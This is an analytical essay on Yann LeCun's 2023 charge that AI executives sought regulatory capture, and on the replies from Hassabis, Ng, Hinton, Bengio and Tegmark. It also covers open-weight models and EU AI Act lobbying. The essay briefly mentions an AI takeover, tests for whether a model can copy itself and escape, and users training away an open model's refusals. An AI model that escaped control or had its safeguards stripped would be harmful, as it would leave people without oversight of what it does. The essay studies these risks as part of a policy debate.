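# Yann LeCun's 2023 charge that AI company leaders sought regulatory capture

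## What did LeCun accuse the AI company leaders and scientists of?

On 29 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of three rival companies of lobbying for rules that would leave a few firms in control of AI. He named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He made the accusation on X, in a reply to Max Tegmark, an MIT physics professor who campaigns for AI safety. LeCun added that Tegmark and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were helping the lobbyists by warning of catastrophe. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI.

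LeCun accused the executives of attempting "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes public rules to serve itself at the public's expense.

### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

The quarrel was about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed it. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum announcement from the time, noted that none from Meta did.

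Politicians soon repeated the wording. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used it in September, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence in a speech on 26 October, as the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported. On 1 and 2 November, Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that included the phrase "catastrophic harm". GZERO Media's *Ok doomer* singled out that phrase as one of the declaration's focal points.

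A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023) noted complaints about its narrow guest list and its attention to hypothetical future dangers. As the summit opened, Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had called the fears a "moral panic" and warned against regulating too early. LeCun published his post three days before the summit opened, so it reached people who were about to discuss what governments should do.

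### Open and closed models

LeCun was defending open models. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. A model is open if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it, train it further and build on it. If the weights are kept private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through the company that runs it. In 2023 both sides usually called open models "open source AI".

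OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their leading models closed, but in July 2023 Meta let the public download the weights of Llama 2. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* rated Llama 2 at about the level of GPT-3.5, one generation behind OpenAI's best model. In a collection of his posts on the AI platform Hugging Face, LeCun recalled that strong interest in the first Llama and in Meta's earlier free software had convinced the company's leadership that the benefits of an open release would far outweigh the risks.

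A safety rule can burden open models much more than closed ones. The owner of a closed model can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have copied, and a user with modest skill can train away the model's refusals. So a law that held developers responsible for what others do with their models might cost a closed company some money but make open release impossible, even if it never mentioned open models. People worried about misuse see the same facts as a reason to have such a law.

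### Two senses of regulatory capture

The classic account of regulatory capture is the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit, contrary to the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He listed what they can want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products (butter producers would like to see margarine suppressed) and fixed prices. Barriers to entry have an advantage over cash subsidies, which attract newcomers who then take a share. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be licensing, a requirement to get government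 permission before training or releasing a model.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article. They also think he assumed a conflict between private and public interests that he needed to establish. For instance, Stigler found that American states with longer railway hauls set looser weight limits for trucks, and he inferred that railways in those states had less reason to hold back a competitor. But long hauls may just reflect a thin population, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people in thinly populated states. A rule can benefit an industry and the public alike, so LeCun's charge requires both proof that OpenAI or Anthropic would profit from a licence and some reason to think the public would lose.

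*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. On this definition, companies can capture regulation by lobbying to weaken or prevent rules as well as by lobbying for strict ones. The 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation. Most commentators on AI nevertheless use the word in Stigler's sense, and LeCun plainly did. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, and give LeCun as an example. Meta's opposition to rules on AI research is itself open to suspicion under the broader definition.

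### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains why companies want regulation. An idea of the economist Bruce Yandle's better fits scientists who want it but have nothing to sell. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Each group gains from the other's support, whether or not they conspire.

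In a later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle stressed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but would have no use for a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups were delighted. Miners of cleaner western coal lost out, and Yandle thought people who wanted clean air did too in some places.

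The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), then a member of Meta's board, applied the scheme to AI in June in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using Prohibition as the example instead of Sunday closing. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open source. He argued that the bootleggers usually win and offered the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as proof. Reformers wanted to break up the big banks, he said, but the banks took over the drafting and came out larger. In July he said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" and that their lobbying was aimed at open source as well as start-ups. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, reported that Andreessen's firm would not say which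 companies he meant.

LeCun's charge has the same two parts, with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the bootleggers and Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio as the Baptists. He went further than Andreessen in naming people, but he was kinder to the Baptists. Andreessen had suggested that some of them were also bootleggers, because universities and think tanks paid them to spread alarm. LeCun told Hinton on 31 October that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted AI research under lock and key. He later conceded that Hassabis, at least, was sincere, which blurs the line between the two groups. LeCun had also recommended a reply to the libertarian parts of another Andreessen manifesto that October, so he was not simply repeating Andreessen's politics.

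None of this affects whether the Baptists are right. Alcohol may do great harm even if smugglers profit from a ban on it, and Andreessen himself conceded that people have to answer the warnings on their merits.

### The post of 29 October

Tegmark started the exchange with a post, which DailyAI reproduces. He asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms" and thanked Sunak and von der Leyen for taking existential risk seriously. He wrote that the case for it came from Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook), Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and that opponents could not refute it "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". Tegmark was attributing the lobbying to LeCun's side, while three of the people he cited for his own, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, were chief executives.

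At least one reader seems to have objected to this in a proposed note on X, where users can suggest and rate corrections to posts. The user wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "engaged in corporate lobbying, not battling against corporate lobbying". Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves the note with a rating from 30 October. The archive stores the note separately from the post that prompted it, so the link to Tegmark is an inference from the wording, though a natural one.

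LeCun made the same objection in his first line: Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, he answered, "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment". A copy of his whole reply survives in a forum thread, *Regulate Us!*. Set out in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are lobbying governments on a large scale. (A factual claim.)
2. They are doing so in order to capture the regulation of AI. (A claim about motive.)
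3. Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio, by warning of doom, give "ammunition" to people who are lobbying for a ban on open AI research and development. (A claim about effects.)
4. If the warnings succeed, regulation will put an end to open models. (A prediction.)
5. A few companies on the American West Coast and in China will then control AI platforms. (A prediction.)
6. Because people will get their knowledge and culture through those platforms, the same companies will control what people read and know. (A prediction.)

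Some press reports got parts of this wrong. The Decoder named Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei, and took the post to be directed at Hinton, Bengio and Russell, when LeCun was addressing Tegmark. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* names the three executives correctly. A CNBC report, which NBC Chicago ran as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, quotes LeCun accurately on "fearmongering campaigns" and on control by "a small number of companies". But its reporter wrote that the executives were fueling calls for a ban on highly advanced AI. LeCun had said this of the scientists, and he meant a ban on open research and development.

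LeCun said that the three executives were attempting regulatory capture, and in the next sentence he said that certain people were lobbying for a ban on open research. He never quite said that these were the same people, though readers can easily assume so. A company can want a licensing system without wanting open models banned, so evidence that it supports licensing doesn't show that it supports a ban. LeCun also didn't support his claim about motive. He mentioned no bill, meeting or document in which any of the three had asked for a rule that would shut out rivals.

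LeCun's predictions are conditional. He said concentration would "inevitably" follow if the campaigns succeeded or if regulation abolished open models. The weakest step in his argument is from the warnings to the end of open models, since a government that believes the warnings has many choices short of a ban, such as asking developers to report their safety tests.

The link between losing open models and control by a few companies is much stronger. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can afford it, and if they all keep their weights private, everyone else has to use AI on their terms. LeCun cared about this because he expected AI systems to become "the repository of all human knowledge and culture". He thought no single company could make that repository representative. Contributors from all over the world would have to build it, much as they built Wikipedia, and they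 would do so only if the platform were open. In another post he predicted free base models, which crowds of contributors would refine and companies would turn into products. Somebody still has to pay for the base models, and in 2023 that was often Meta, which had its own commercial reasons.

### LeCun's supporting premises

To support his argument, LeCun wrote that the "vast majority" of his academic colleagues favoured open research and development, and that very few believed in the doomsday scenarios. He cited no survey. He called Tegmark, Hinton, Bengio and Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions". Taken literally, that is false, because the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists Peter Norvig, Ian Goodfellow and Andrew Barto, who between them helped to write the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. This does not refute his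 claim about the majority, since a few hundred people could sign while thousands of researchers remained unconvinced. LeCun also conflated two opinions, since a researcher may want open research and still think that AI could end in disaster.

His technical premise was that people can build powerful AI that stays under control. Today's language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and LeCun thought it was a mistake to extrapolate from their weaknesses to future AI. He proposed systems that act to satisfy objectives, including guardrails. He argued that these systems would be safe because people would set the objectives and guardrails.

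This is the main disagreement between him and the scientists. Even if people choose a system's objectives, they may choose badly, or training may produce a system that doesn't pursue what they chose. LeCun was also describing a design that was still a research project, whereas the open models at issue in 2023 were ordinary language models. Even if the design worked, anyone who downloaded an open model could replace the objectives "we" had set.

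LeCun's last premise concerned what governments should regulate. On 1 November he wrote that rules on the deployment of products were fine, and that they were necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He opposed regulation of research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". He meant compute thresholds, under which a rule applies to any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. President Biden's executive order of 30 October had just introduced one. LeCun compared them to an old export control on computers faster than one gigaflops (a billion calculations per second), which by 2000 covered the Sony PlayStation 2. The comparison is a stronger argument against a threshold that is never updated than against thresholds in general, since a regulator can raise them as hardware improves.

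In the post to Tegmark, LeCun gave a different reason. He wrote that asking for regulation of research assumes that researchers and their organisations are "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil", and that they are not. This seems inconsistent with his opening charge against three of the people who run those organisations, although someone can seek a monopoly without being self-destructive. The inference is doubtful in any case. Governments regulate research on dangerous viruses without assuming that virologists are evil. The risk that careful people will make mistakes, or be rushed by competition, is reason enough.

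It is also unclear whether LeCun's distinction between research and products makes the release of an open model research or a product. LeCun considered publishing weights part of open research, so he saw a rule against it as a rule against research. But a business could also download Llama 2's weights and use them the same day. If governments regulate only finished products, the duty to make an open model safe passes to whoever builds a product with it, and someone who downloads the weights for private use may never offer one.

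## How did Hassabis, Tegmark and Hinton reply, and what did Andrew Ng add?

Demis Hassabis replied two days later, in a CNBC interview on 31 October that NBC Chicago carried. He said "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann" and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He worried about harms that were already close, such as misinformation, deepfakes and biased systems, and that bad actors might use a general-purpose technology for ends its makers never intended. In the longer run, he worried about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every task, and about how to give it the right goals and keep it under control. He wanted governments to start on rules early, and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

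Hassabis answered the charge about motive, as far as a denial can, but not the charge of lobbying. DeepMind was advising the British government on AI before the Bletchley summit, and whether that was self-serving depends on what the company asked for. In CNBC's report of the interview, Hassabis named no rule that he wanted or opposed, though he did want countries to agree on standards and thought China should take part in the talks.

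Hassabis came closest to addressing open models when he called misuse "a question about proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over who has it and how far it spreads. His worry therefore suggests some limit on releasing powerful models, even without a risk of extinction. He didn't propose one, but LeCun could fairly have taken the remark as confirmation of his fears. In his posts on Hugging Face, LeCun granted that a language model might save someone a bit of time in looking up how to build a bioweapon, but asked whether that person could do the hard laboratory work. That is an empirical question, and the answer could change as models improve.

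Of the three executives LeCun accused, only Hassabis answered him directly. Altman and Amodei seem not to have replied to reporters who covered the quarrel.

### Andrew Ng's version of the charge

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain and once taught Altman, made a similar accusation in the Australian Financial Review on 30 October. He said some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) also quotes him as calling this fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would damage the open-source community. He objected mainly to licensing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*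 (2023), he thought proposals to license AI combined two bad ideas, the fear of extinction and burdensome licensing requirements, into one "massively, colossally dumb idea". He said he favoured thoughtful regulation.

Ng was more careful in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, his Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it might happen. Some described a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon. Others thought AI might wipe out humanity inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species without noticing. Ng found these accounts "frustratingly vague". He wrote that he couldn't prove them wrong, but that he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead hostile aliens here. The comparison is a little unfair to the people he interviewed, since governments often act on unproven dangers, and the useful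 question is how likely the danger is.

Ng also changed the accusation in his letter. In the interview, he had said companies were creating the fear. In the letter, he didn't doubt that many worried people were sincere, and the people he listed as having money to gain from fear were public speakers, non-profits and legislators. He discussed large companies separately, saying their lobbyists were telling policy makers that AI was so dangerous that large models should need a licence. It is much easier to believe that companies exploit a fear than that they invented it. Ng had written in June, in *Existential Risk?* (2023), that scientists he really respected, including Hinton and Bengio, held this fear, and that he felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" about it.

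LeCun welcomed the letter as "a nice piece", but his charge differs from Ng's. LeCun accused three named people of lobbying to capture regulation, though his post of 29 October didn't say that they had made the danger up. Ng did allege invented fear, at least in the interview, but he named nobody. His charge is very hard to refute because every company could assume he meant another one. Ng was more specific about the rule, however. He spoke of licences for large models, and anyone can check whether a company asked for those. LeCun spoke of a ban on open research, but didn't show that any of the three had publicly demanded one.

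A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, Ng repeated that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors. But he also wrote that any one person's motives are "hard to guess" and that he would rather argue about what a policy does. He described how somebody could become an alarmist without being dishonest. The person wins praise for a mild warning, is encouraged to give a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent. This seems right, though it applies equally to people praised for dismissing the danger.

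Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, attacked the same warnings from the left. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes her as calling them a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its products and strengthen its position. Critics of this kind think companies gain by escaping rules, because talk of extinction distracts governments from copyright theft and lost jobs, whereas Ng thought companies would gain from new rules. A company might want both, with strict rules on model releases and none on copyright, but evidence for one account isn't evidence for the other. Ng himself had combined the two in his June letter, which cited with approval an argument that time spent on doomsday scenarios is time not spent on privacy or antitrust law.

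### Hinton's two replies

On 31 October, Hinton replied that Ng was claiming the idea of extinction by AI was "a big-tech conspiracy". In the text that DailyAI reproduces, Hinton said one datapoint didn't fit this claim: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat".

Hinton's resignation from Google in May is good evidence about his motives, since he would not have needed to leave if he had wanted to help the company by frightening people. It is also weak evidence against the cruder form of Ng's theory. If Google had been eager to spread fear of extinction, one of its most famous scientists should have been able to do so from inside. But Hinton may simply have wanted to speak without worrying about how his words affected his employer, which is compatible with almost any view of what Google wanted.

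Hinton's resignation has no bearing on what companies did with his warnings afterwards. In Yandle's story, the bootleggers don't have to pay the Baptists or even talk to them. Hinton's independence might make him more useful to a lobbyist, because legislators have less reason to distrust him. Hinton used the word "conspiracy", but the claim in Ng's newsletter requires only that some lobbyists repeat what sincere people say.

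LeCun took this line with Hinton the same day, writing that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to "protect their business by banning open research, open-source code, and open-access models". Two days earlier, he had left it unclear whether the executives who were lobbying were also the people who wanted a ban. He now said that those who wanted a ban had a business to protect, but he still didn't say which business, or where anyone had proposed the ban.

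Elon Musk, who had recently founded an AI company, gave Ng a different answer. He wrote that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from "some startup in a garage". If so, a government could regulate the giant clusters and leave small companies alone, which would protect start-ups that train small models. It would do less for start-ups that build on free models from a company like Meta, because Meta needs giant clusters to train them.

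Hinton's other reply that day was sarcastic. LeCun had asked whether Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source. Hinton wrote, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," and said the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. LeCun answered that people design AI "to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and that he did not see the analogy's relevance. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* prints both posts.

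LeCun had argued in one of the posts on Hugging Face that defenders can use AI just as attackers can. Hinton was pointing out that having the same technology doesn't always protect defenders, since owning a bigger bomb doesn't stop a smaller one from going off. The designers' intentions don't matter if other people can use the technology differently.

LeCun made that remark about defenders while commenting on another user's post, which contains a better argument. The user wrote that if AI becomes good at finding security flaws, software will soon be much more secure, presumably because its owners would use AI to find and fix them. Wide access might then favour the defence. But this depends on the kind of attack. A software company can send out a patch in days, while a vaccine against a new virus takes far longer to make and distribute. So the nuclear analogy is too pessimistic about some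 uses of open models but may not be about others. LeCun also endorsed a post which argued that rules inspired by nuclear weapons wouldn't stop people from building powerful AI but would protect technology companies from competition. That was his regulatory capture charge again, and it didn't settle whether the rules were needed.

### What LeCun conceded

LeCun softened his charge within days. He had responded to Ng's interview by joking that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was releasing open models and "not lying about AI existential risk", which implied that the other companies were lying. VentureBeat reported that he then added, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used", although he had used it in the joke.

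LeCun thought that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk" but were wrong and exaggerated it. He blamed an "unwarranted superiority complex", which he said led them to think that they could be trusted with powerful AI and the public couldn't. He said it also led them to expect superhuman AI soon, and to expect it to have all the characteristics of current language models. In another post he complained that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman had scared governments, but wrote that he knew "Demis, at least, is sincere in his claims".

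This changes what LeCun has to prove. If an executive asks for licensing to keep out rivals and doesn't believe in the danger, the executive is a bootlegger, and exposing the motive is a good reply. But an executive who does believe in the danger might make the same request, thinking that a few careful companies will handle it better than millions of strangers. The complaint against that executive is that they are mistaken and perhaps arrogant. To support it, LeCun has to show that the danger is small or that openness reduces it. Tegmark had already asked him for those arguments.

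LeCun had said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting" capture, which is hard to maintain about Hassabis while vouching for his sincerity. By vouching for Hassabis "at least", LeCun left the other two under suspicion, but he gave no evidence for treating them differently. Sincerity doesn't fully clear anyone, though. People easily come to believe what benefits them, and a chief executive who is honestly afraid may employ lobbyists who shape the details of a rule in the company's favor. A rule can also protect the largest companies when nobody intended it to.

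LeCun did not withdraw the accusation. In November he shared a post under the words "AI regulatory capture recipe", whose steps included terrifying the public with vague threats, employing true believers and letting the government eliminate the competition. Years later, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he was blunter than in 2023. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal".

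### Tegmark and Bengio on the risk itself

According to LeCun, Tegmark replied by asking him again why he thought AI wouldn't kill everyone, and said that existential risk was a separate issue from open source.

Tegmark was right that the questions are logically separate, but a government choosing a policy has to consider them together. If the danger is real, it matters a great deal that nobody can recall published weights. LeCun thought openness made AI safer, as he believed it had done for operating systems and internet software, so he saw open source as part of the answer to Tegmark's question.

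Bengio made a similar reply on 2 November, in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He said LeCun was claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows". He added that LeCun, like him, thought AI might plausibly reach human-level capabilities in anything from a few years to a few decades. Given this uncertainty, Bengio thought it dangerous to reassure people without strong evidence. This argument doesn't require showing that catastrophe is likely, so it partly answers Ng's complaint that the scenarios were vague. It is less useful for choosing a rule, because many rules could be defended on the ground that nobody knows.

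Bengio also accepted part of LeCun's concern. He called the concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk, and said governments should listen to independent voices as well as technology companies. This advice fits poorly with LeCun's theory, since LeCun had accused him of helping those companies. The week before, Bengio and Hinton had joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, which would cost the biggest spenders most.

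In late November Hinton wrote that because LeCun thought the risk of an AI takeover was minuscule, he must be giving great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of "many other equally qualified experts". LeCun replied that he just thought those experts' assumptions were wrong. Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* reports the exchange.

LeCun is entitled to think so, and counting Turing Awards can't settle a scientific question. But Hinton's argument only has to show that the risk isn't near zero. Someone who accepts that several equally informed people might be right can't reasonably put it there, even if those people are probably wrong. The same argument counts against near certainty of doom, because LeCun is an equally qualified expert who disagrees.

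### Tegmark turns the charge round

By then the quarrel had a bearing on actual legislation, because the European Union was finishing its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted the act to regulate foundation models, the large general models on which companies build many products. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), negotiations stalled on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused to put these models under tighter regulation. They wanted the developers to regulate themselves, with binding rules only for high-risk applications. Meyer explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) that such rules would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

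The French company Mistral, which released open models, had worked for this outcome. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a foundation model to a programming language in a statement that Willison (2023) quotes. Mensch argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. The comparison has some force, but a programming language can't write malware when a user asks for it.

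LeCun backed Mistral. In a post on Hugging Face, he summarised its position as regulating products rather than technology, or at the very least not regulating open models "in ways that favor incumbents". When a critic described the exemption for foundation models as a last-second attempt by big tech, LeCun replied that the dispute was between open and closed AI. He listed Mistral, the German company Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Meta, IBM and "the entire startup ecosystem" on the open side. Meta and IBM are very big technology companies, however, and OpenAI also stood to gain because the exemption would have covered GPT-4 as well as Mistral's models.

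In October Tegmark had complained in general terms of "corporate lobbying" on LeCun's side. Mistral's lobbying let him point to a specific lobbyist, company and clause in a bill, which was more detail than LeCun had offered against Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder, led the lobbying. He had been the French minister for digital affairs until the year before and was close to President Macron. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits him with a key role in pushing the French government to oppose the rules. On 26 November, during an argument on X, Tegmark told O that former officeholders shouldn't engage in politics related to their old portfolio.

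The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LeCun, described the fight in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*. He wrote that O "snidely" interrupted an argument between Tegmark and LeCun, and that LeCun then rushed to defend O. Marcus declared Tegmark the winner, but he was hardly neutral, since he was urging readers to lobby for the act. In *Crisis point in AI?* he had already called the draft law a potential "victim of regulatory capture", using the phrase in its broader sense, which includes the weakening of rules.

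Tegmark's objection has the same limitation as LeCun's original charge. O's past as a minister is a good reason to look closely at how France came to its position, but it doesn't affect whether Mensch's argument about programming languages is sound. Mistral was also a young company trying to compete with much larger ones, so Stigler's account of an established industry shutting out newcomers doesn't fit it well.

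In December, LeCun wrote that the EU AI Act's rules on foundation models had been "added late in the text". Marcus called this a flagrant lie in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, and dated the first mention of the rules to the middle of May 2022. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, so LeCun was right that the rules were added later. But by Marcus's dating, they had been under discussion for about eighteen months when France, Germany and Italy rejected them.

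## Were the three companies seeking rules that would shut out rivals?

Nobody could inspect the executives' motives, but their companies' lobbying is easier to check. To support LeCun's charge, a critic has to show that the companies pushed for rules that would have hurt both open rivals and the public. Showing that the executives were sincere or stood to profit doesn't settle the matter. People often skip the question of public harm, but a rule can suit a company and still be a good rule, and a warning can be true even if the person who gives it stands to gain.

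### OpenAI

The best evidence for the charge is Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like his should need a licence, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* also records the reforms he proposed to Senator John Kennedy. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to test their models for safety before release, including whether a model can copy itself and escape. Independent auditors would check the results.

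OpenAI did push for a rule of the kind that Stigler's theory predicts. It is harder to say whether the rule would have hurt open rivals, because Altman repeatedly told the senators that he didn't want that. He suggested a compute threshold as the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but he would have preferred to go by dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted different, lighter rules for developers of less capable models, because "we don't wanna stop our open source community". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing as models approached artificial general intelligence, not for what they could do in 2023.

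This exemption would spare a student who adapts a small model, but LeCun was defending models like Llama, which Meta trained at great expense and then gave away. A threshold that covered OpenAI's future models would eventually cover Meta's too. Meta would then have trouble passing any test that relied on a model's refusals, because users of an open model can remove them. Altman also saw some good in the concentration that LeCun feared. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for only a few companies to make the most advanced models, Altman said there were both dangers and benefits, and that one benefit was having fewer companies for the authorities to watch.

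Altman acknowledged the danger of rules that a company like his could handle and a smaller one couldn't. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, then called this regulatory capture and warned that the burden might become so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Marcus still wanted an agency, and he said Altman's fears were sincere. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Whether licensing would have left the public worse off depends on how dangerous the licensed models would have been, which LeCun and Altman disagreed about.

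Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had provided more evidence for the charge in March. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or the hardware behind it, and Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that this was mainly because of competition. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he also told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. He expected safety to matter more as models improved, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In a clip from April, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted LeCun's point that open source keeps power from concentrating in the hands of the builders, but still thought it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models of the future.

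Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept its own secrets, and a company can keep its methods secret without wanting the law to stop others from publishing theirs. But his remarks show that OpenAI had a commercial reason for secrecy before it had a pressing safety reason, so its safety arguments deserve careful checking. Still, someone running a cynical safety campaign would hardly have said this to two reporters.

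The dates also count against the idea that Altman made up his fears to help his lobbying. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI product to protect, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI's Mark Chen has made a similar point about timing. As OpenAI grew, Altman talked about extinction less. In an interview shortly before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 blog post the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Someone using fear to win regulation would presumably talk about it more as legislation came closer. A cynic could answer that frightening talk helped a young company attract money and staff, and that Altman dropped it once OpenAI had both. That may be so, but LeCun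 didn't accuse him of using fear to raise money.

OpenAI had lobbied for weaker rules in Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that requires transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. It also recommended scrapping an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The European Parliament's June 2023 version left that amendment out and gave the makers of foundation models fewer duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign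 group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of policymakers.

Perrigo contrasted these papers with Altman's public calls for regulation. The contrast is a little unfair, since OpenAI wrote the papers before ChatGPT came out, about eight months before the Senate hearing, and Altman may have changed his mind in between. But in May 2023, the month of the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the act. He soon took this back.

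Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied the EU to place the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to a risky use, rather than on the often larger companies that build the general-purpose system. This is very close to LeCun's own 2023 recommendation that governments regulate products and leave research and development alone, and nearly the opposite of the policy he accused the executives of seeking. It could still be capture in the broader sense, because it would move costs from large developers onto their smaller customers.

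In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to a Fortune (2025) article that contrasted this appearance with his earlier one. He and OpenAI gave up on licensing rather easily, whether OpenAI had wanted it as a barrier against rivals or Altman had thought it necessary for safety.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to judge separately because it belongs to Google, whose known lobbying in these years was mostly against strict rules. Google lobbied in Brussels and also wrote to the state senator who introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) with concerns about the bill, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Hassabis wanted governments to start early on regulation, but that isn't the same as asking for a rule that shuts out rivals.

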